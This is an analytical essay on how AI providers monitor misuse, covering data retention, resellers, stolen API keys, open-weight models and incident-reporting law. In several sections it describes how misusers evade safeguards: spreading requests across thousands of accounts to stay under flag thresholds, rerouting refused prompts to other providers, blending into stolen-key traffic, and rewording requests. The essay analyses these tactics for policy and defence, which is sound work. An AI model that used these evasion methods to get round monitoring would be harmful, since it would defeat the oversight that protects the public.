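On 9 June 2026 Anthropic began requiring 30 days of data storage for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, even for customers who had zero data retention on other models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* justifies the rule partly by the need to catch attackers who send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will work. The company expected the rule to be unpopular and to put its business at risk, "especially if competitors do not follow", according to a risk report quoted in Business Today's *Zero retention vs data logs*.

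OpenAI did not adopt the same storage rule. On 19 August it promised to keep offering zero data retention for its most capable models and previewed a system called Private Safety Processing, which it was testing with early customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). On 1 September, Anthropic announced a similar system in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* and gave eligible customers zero data retention on Fable until that system was ready. Anthropic planned to release an early version on 23 November, according to Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*. Anthropic had relaxed its storage rule after less than three months, which suggests that one company will struggle to keep such a rule while its main rival does not have one.

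In both systems, the customer can keep the exchanges in its own cloud storage under its own encryption keys. The provider's software scans them for patterns that no single exchange would reveal. When it finds one, it sends the customer an alert with the details and alerts the provider without giving it access to the text.

The main difference is that Anthropic will require storage for its top models once the temporary exemption ends, while OpenAI lists Private Safety Processing as an option alongside ordinary zero data retention. OpenAI can also withdraw zero data retention from a customer to investigate a severe risk, and then have people read what its classifiers flag. It has to notify the customer in writing beforehand, which is reasonable if the customer has one rogue employee but would also warn a customer that is itself the source of the risk.

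These systems should work well for a bank that wants to know about a rogue employee or a stolen key. They are much weaker when the customer is responsible for the misuse. The platform that gave virologists covert access to Claude, for example, used a service with zero data retention to hide its users' requests. Under the new systems, the operators of such a platform would receive the alerts about themselves. The provider could still ban the account, but it couldn't first read the exchanges to check the alert, and most alerts are false when misuse is rare. Neither company's announcement gives a recall or false-positive rate.

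Anthropic's storage rule also leaves out the models on which the company has found the most misuse. Anthropic says every case in its September report involved Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models, except one of illicit distillation, which means training a rival model on Claude's answers without permission. Fable hardly appears in the report, perhaps because its safeguards are stronger. Customers can still get zero data retention on Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. This is defensible for models that can do less harm, but the spies and criminals who stole data in 2026 did so with models outside the rule.

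Some campaigns last much longer than 30 days, such as the Iranian one that placed articles over about 15 months. But providers can keep flagged exchanges for longer. In November 2025, Anthropic's policy allowed it to keep flagged chats for up to two years and the classifiers' scores for up to seven. The 30-day limit therefore matters mainly for misuse that no monitor flagged at the time.

### Cloud partners

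Many businesses use Claude or OpenAI's models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft instead of buying directly from the developer. Blocking can work the same way on these platforms, and Anthropic applies its real-time classifiers to Fable and Mythos on every platform.

The records that providers store vary more. Google Cloud keeps logs of all exchanges with Fable, Mythos and OpenAI's recent models for up to 30 days, unless the model's developer has approved an exemption. Google and the developer both run automated searches on these logs. This rule is stricter than the one for most of Google's own Gemini models, but it covers Claude Opus and Sonnet only when a customer uses them within a programme for vetted cybersecurity work.

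The records may also be split between companies. According to Anthropic's guidance as of July 2026, data from customers on Amazon Bedrock or Google's platform stays in those companies' clouds, although Google requires customers of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to share their data with Anthropic for abuse monitoring. Someone with one account at Anthropic and another at Amazon could look like two unrelated customers. No company appears to have published how much traffic arrives through partners or how often it links such accounts.

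### Resellers

A reseller buys access to a model and passes on other people's requests, often from countries where the provider offers no service. The provider's blocking classifiers still scan each exchange, and log review can still find harmful ones. But the account's history combines requests from many people, and banning the account doesn't stop any of them from finding another reseller.

Resellers can also spread one person's requests over many accounts, which defeats counting flags per account. Anthropic says Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, reached Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. If a reseller spread an attacker's 50 harmful requests over that many accounts at random, the chance that no account received more than one would be about 80 percent. No account would come near the seven-flag threshold in the earlier example.

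Anthropic's distillation cases give some idea of the size of this gap. The company attributes about 190 million exchanges between March and July 2026 to five Chinese AI companies, 151 million of them to Alibaba. These companies generally used proxy services, resellers that disguise where requests come from. The total is a minimum for disguised traffic because it counts only what Anthropic detected. It also doesn't measure dangerous help, since most of the exchanges were used to train or test other models.

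Some people behind these requests did not know they were using Claude. In ten days, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Anthropic without telling the customers. One user, who Anthropic believes was probably linked to the Chinese military, thought Moonshot's model was analysing camera footage of a person under surveillance. Anthropic could read the request but could not ban the user, who had no account with Anthropic.

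Providers can look for resellers without reading conversations. Anthropic searches for irregular account activity, tries to trace a whole network to one organisation before acting, and can require users to verify their identity. Bans alone have a limited effect. When Anthropic closed nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second set of accounts.

### Stolen keys

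Software that uses a model through an API identifies itself with a key, which works like a password. Someone who steals a key can use the model for free, and the provider records the requests as the owner's. If the owner has zero data retention, the provider doesn't store the thief's exchanges. If the owner is a vetted laboratory, the provider may have turned off some of its blocking, which would also apply to the thief's requests.

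A reviewer's best chance of spotting a stolen key is a sudden change in its use, such as when a key used for months to write product descriptions is then used to probe other companies' networks. The change may not be obvious if the thief's requests are mixed in with the owner's. One hacktivist ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys by blending in this way. Anthropic argues that stolen keys are hard to detect unless someone can monitor traffic for abnormal behaviour, and its new system looks for signs of stolen keys.

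When a key is stolen, the customer and the provider both want the misuse stopped, and the customer knows better what its software should be doing. OpenAI advises customers to revoke an exposed key promptly and replace it. There is no published estimate of how much misuse uses stolen keys, but demand for them is clearly high. In one campaign, a criminal group attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days after stealing another AI vendor's keys.

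### Moving to another provider

The developer of the virologists' platform automatically routed requests that Claude would refuse to a competitor's model. After Anthropic's bans, the developer added a test that failed if such a request reached Claude. This removed the signal that had exposed the platform, since the investigation began with a blocked request.

Stricter safeguards on one model can also push misuse towards another. Anthropic reports that Zhipu, another Chinese developer, gave up trying to copy Fable's cybersecurity abilities and switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because it considered their safeguards weaker. Other users split the work between providers from the start. The fake dating apps used Claude for conversations and other companies' models for suggested replies and images, so no provider could see the whole operation in its own logs.

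Anthropic shared its findings on both the platform and the dating apps with other AI companies. Such sharing helps after an investigation has succeeded, but providers still get no routine warning when a new customer has just left a competitor after a refusal. To measure how many people switch companies this way, providers would have to match their users' identities, and many customers would object to that.

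### Open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model doesn't receive traffic from downloaded copies, so it can't block completions, review logs or ban users. A company that hosts the model for others can monitor its own customers. But someone who wants to avoid monitoring can run the model privately and leave out any classifier the developer supplies.

When providers do not see or store traffic, they have to rely on testing before release. Testers learn little from refusal rates, because users can retrain a model so that it no longer refuses. Rewording a request can also be enough to avoid a refusal, as Karne found with Gemma. Testers therefore need to find out what the model can do after someone has removed its safety training.

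Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained versions to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and concluded that even these did not reach the level it classes as high risk. A developer that gets a worse result can remove dangerous material from the training data and start again, or keep the weights private.

A developer that releases a model for download also has to get the release decision right the first time. A provider can strengthen the classifiers on a hosted model within days of discovering a jailbreak, but it can't update copies that people have already downloaded. Live monitoring is more likely than testing to find rare failures, but the developer won't see those that happen in downloaded copies. Download counts don't show how people use the copies, so nobody can say how much misuse goes unseen.

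Stricter storage rules could increase the amount of traffic that providers do not see. Forlini (2026) reports in *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* that more companies are considering open models because they want guaranteed control of their data. Most of these companies are no threat, but the model's original developer would also be unable to see anyone who misused their systems.

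### The privacy case and the providers' reply

People give chatbots medical records, legal documents and private worries, and a provider that stores them becomes a target for theft. Business customers also told Anthropic that if another company holds their data, they have to notify their own customers and update contracts. Many also work under rules about who may see privileged legal material or drug-safety reports, so a provider's reviewer may not be allowed to read them even to clear a false alarm.

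Wider human reading would mostly expose innocent people, since false flags usually far outnumber real ones.

The providers reply that they can't recognise some serious attacks by looking at one exchange at a time, and that they limit who sees the data. Anthropic lets only a small group of approved reviewers read the conversations it stores under the June rule, and only through a controlled process, for example after an automated system flags one. Each time a reviewer reads a conversation, the access is recorded in a log that reviewers can't alter. Anthropic also promises not to train on business customers' data without permission. The newer systems go further by letting customers keep the data and read it themselves.

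This is a good solution for large businesses, but it does little for ordinary users. OpenAI's new system doesn't extend to consumer ChatGPT plans. Anthropic removes deleted consumer chats from its storage within 30 days, but if the user has allowed training, it may keep chats in de-identified form for up to five years. A fairer arrangement would give consumers the same limits on human reading that businesses have negotiated. Providers could keep unflagged exchanges only briefly, and have a person review a flag only after a second automated check.

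OpenAI is also testing private inference, which would hide exchanges from the company even while its model processes them, according to Metz. Unless classifiers can run inside the protected system, private inference would end blocking as well as log review.

### What the law requires

Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, a company may keep personal data in identifiable form only for as long as its stated purpose requires, with no fixed number of days. Preventing misuse can be such a purpose, but the provider has to justify the period it chooses, whether 30 days or two years.

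Courts can override a provider's plans to delete data. In May 2025, in a copyright case brought by The New York Times and others, a US magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted themselves. The requirement to keep new chats ended in September 2025. OpenAI said the order did not affect customers with zero data retention, which shows why some businesses value that arrangement for reasons other than protection against hackers.

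The main EU and Californian laws on advanced models require developers to report serious incidents, but not to store every exchange. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which are broadly the most capable ones, to track and document serious incidents and report them without undue delay. This duty took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission can fine developers under the Act from 2 August 2026.

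The EU's code of practice, a voluntary way to show compliance, adds deadlines for the first report. These deadlines run from when a developer learns that its model was involved.

| Incident | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

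Companies that sign the code also agree to check outside sources, such as police and media reports, and to keep their incident records for at least five years.

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Misuse counts only if it causes harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The thefts and espionage that Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed probably do not meet that definition.

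These deadlines start when a developer learns of an incident, so a developer that stores less traffic may have fewer incidents to report. The EU Act's exemptions for open-source models do not cover models with systemic risk, so developers of the most capable open-weight models have the same duty to report. They have no traffic of their own to search, so they have to rely on victims, researchers and the police to tell them about incidents.
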